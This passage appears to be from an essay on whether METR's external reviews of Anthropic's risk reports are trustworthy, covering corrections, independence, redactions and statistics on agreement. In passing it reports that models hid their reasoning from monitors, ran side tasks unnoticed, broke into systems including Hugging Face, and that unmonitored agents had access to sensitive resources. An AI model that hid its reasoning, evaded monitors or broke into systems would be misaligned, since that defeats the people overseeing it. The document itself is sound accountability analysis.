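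| Error | How it came to light | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning | METR asked for details | Less reassuring |
| A test overstated how well Opus 4.6 could hide what it was doing | Anthropic told METR | More reassuring |
| A survey summary counted a missing answer as a "no" | METR reviewed the survey | Slightly less reassuring |
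| Anthropic had missed four break-ins by its models | OpenAI's disclosure, then preparations for a METR review | Less reassuring |
| A biological safeguard had an eleven-month gap | Anthropic found it later | Less reassuring |

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of giving them up. When METR asked for more detail in 2025, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible after all, and revised parts of its pilot report.

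The problem came up again in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure on a larger scale. Mowshowitz lists several other lapses from the same report, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored, unrestricted agents have access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these lapses, since a company interested only in a low risk rating would not have volunteered them.

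One error made a model look too dangerous. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessors in a test of whether models can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about Opus 4.6, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

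The fourth break-in was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had overlooked. According to Anthropic, staff found that set in August while assembling material to share with METR. Here, as with the written reasoning, the company found the problem itself because METR's request made it look at its own records more carefully.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened its grade for familiar chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a *classifier*, an automated filter for dangerous material. Anthropic disclosed this in mid-August 2026, so the gap must have opened by about September 2025, well before the February report. The February grade of "very low but not negligible" therefore didn't account for it.

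That grade was too favourable, but it may not have been biased. An assessor with no stake in the result would have made the same mistake unless they had checked that the filter was working. None of the five METR reviews covered biological weapons, so METR had no reason to check the filter either.

Four of the five corrections made the risk look worse. If corrections were equally likely to make the risk look better or worse, at least four out of five would make it look worse about 19% of the time, so the imbalance could easily be chance. Anthropic and METR may have found other errors that they didn't publish.

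The direction of the corrections is also weak evidence of bias because many safety claims amount to "we looked and found nothing", and a later discovery can only make such a claim look worse. Even an unbiased company would see most of its corrections go this way. Stronger evidence would be that Anthropic found errors that made its models look dangerous sooner than errors that made them look safe. The error in the hiding test surfaced within weeks of the report, while the biological gap went unnoticed for most of a year, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

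### Can METR be independent of the companies it reviews?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared this to bank regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside a bank.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR for its candour but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

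Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, so the comparison with banks makes METR look like a stronger check than it is. Even with those powers, German supervisors approved risk models that turned out to be biased.

Money seems to be a smaller problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its investigation of Anthropic's research in the autumn, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

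However, METR depends on developers for future access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories to hire them again. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access.

Anthropic has also had some control over what METR publishes. For the pilot, a nondisclosure agreement let the company review the text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. For the October 2026 review, it could veto the whole document or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions, and that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusion. Even if a company never uses its veto, reviewers who know about it may soften their draft before the company sees it, and if a company did block a review, the public might never hear about it.

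METR had much more access in the November investigation, but the public got much less evidence from it. Brinsa writes that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company can say whether the result would have been embarrassing.

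Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it had seen but couldn't discuss. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

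Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the review was meant to measure. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its research, and outsiders can't tell when it applies.

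The redactions probably didn't make Anthropic look safer than METR thought it was. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted case for a speed-up was stronger than the public one, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusion. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the investigation at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted version.

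Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. She considers METR's report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a fairly good example, although METR withheld the prompts and code it used.

A reviewer would also be less dependent if someone other than the company's management requested the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz says it didn't.

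METR's conduct so far counts against the idea that Anthropic has captured it. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that the company's public report said it had not reached. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR was not simply confirming what it already believed. But a reviewer that wanted to keep its access might criticise a company's arguments and still hesitate to reject the company's headline grade. METR didn't reject the grade in any of its five reviews, so the reviews don't rule this out.

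### How much five agreements can prove

If METR tended to reject Anthropic's grades half the time, it would accept five in a row only about 3% of the time, so very frequent disagreement is unlikely. But if it tended to reject one grade in five, it would still accept five in a row about 33% of the time. The five reviews also provide less evidence than five independent ones would, because they come from one organisation and cover similar models and arguments.

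METR also started each review from Anthropic's grade, which may have anchored its judgement, as the carmaker's figures anchored Viscusi's mock jurors. Reviews would be a much better test if reviewers wrote down their own estimates before reading the developer's, especially if both sides used numbers.

The clearest disagreement was over whether AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, which is a question about a threshold rather than a grade. This is what the evidence from banks would suggest, because only the threshold finding can require the company to delay a model. But it is a single case, and Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's.

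We can't infer much about other developers from these reviews, since Anthropic volunteered for them and may be more careful than the rest. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed some outside access, joining Anthropic in METR's spring assessment. Before the next assessment, METR could ask all four companies for sealed estimates of their own risk of rogue deployment, estimate each company's risk without seeing theirs, and then publish both sets of estimates side by side.
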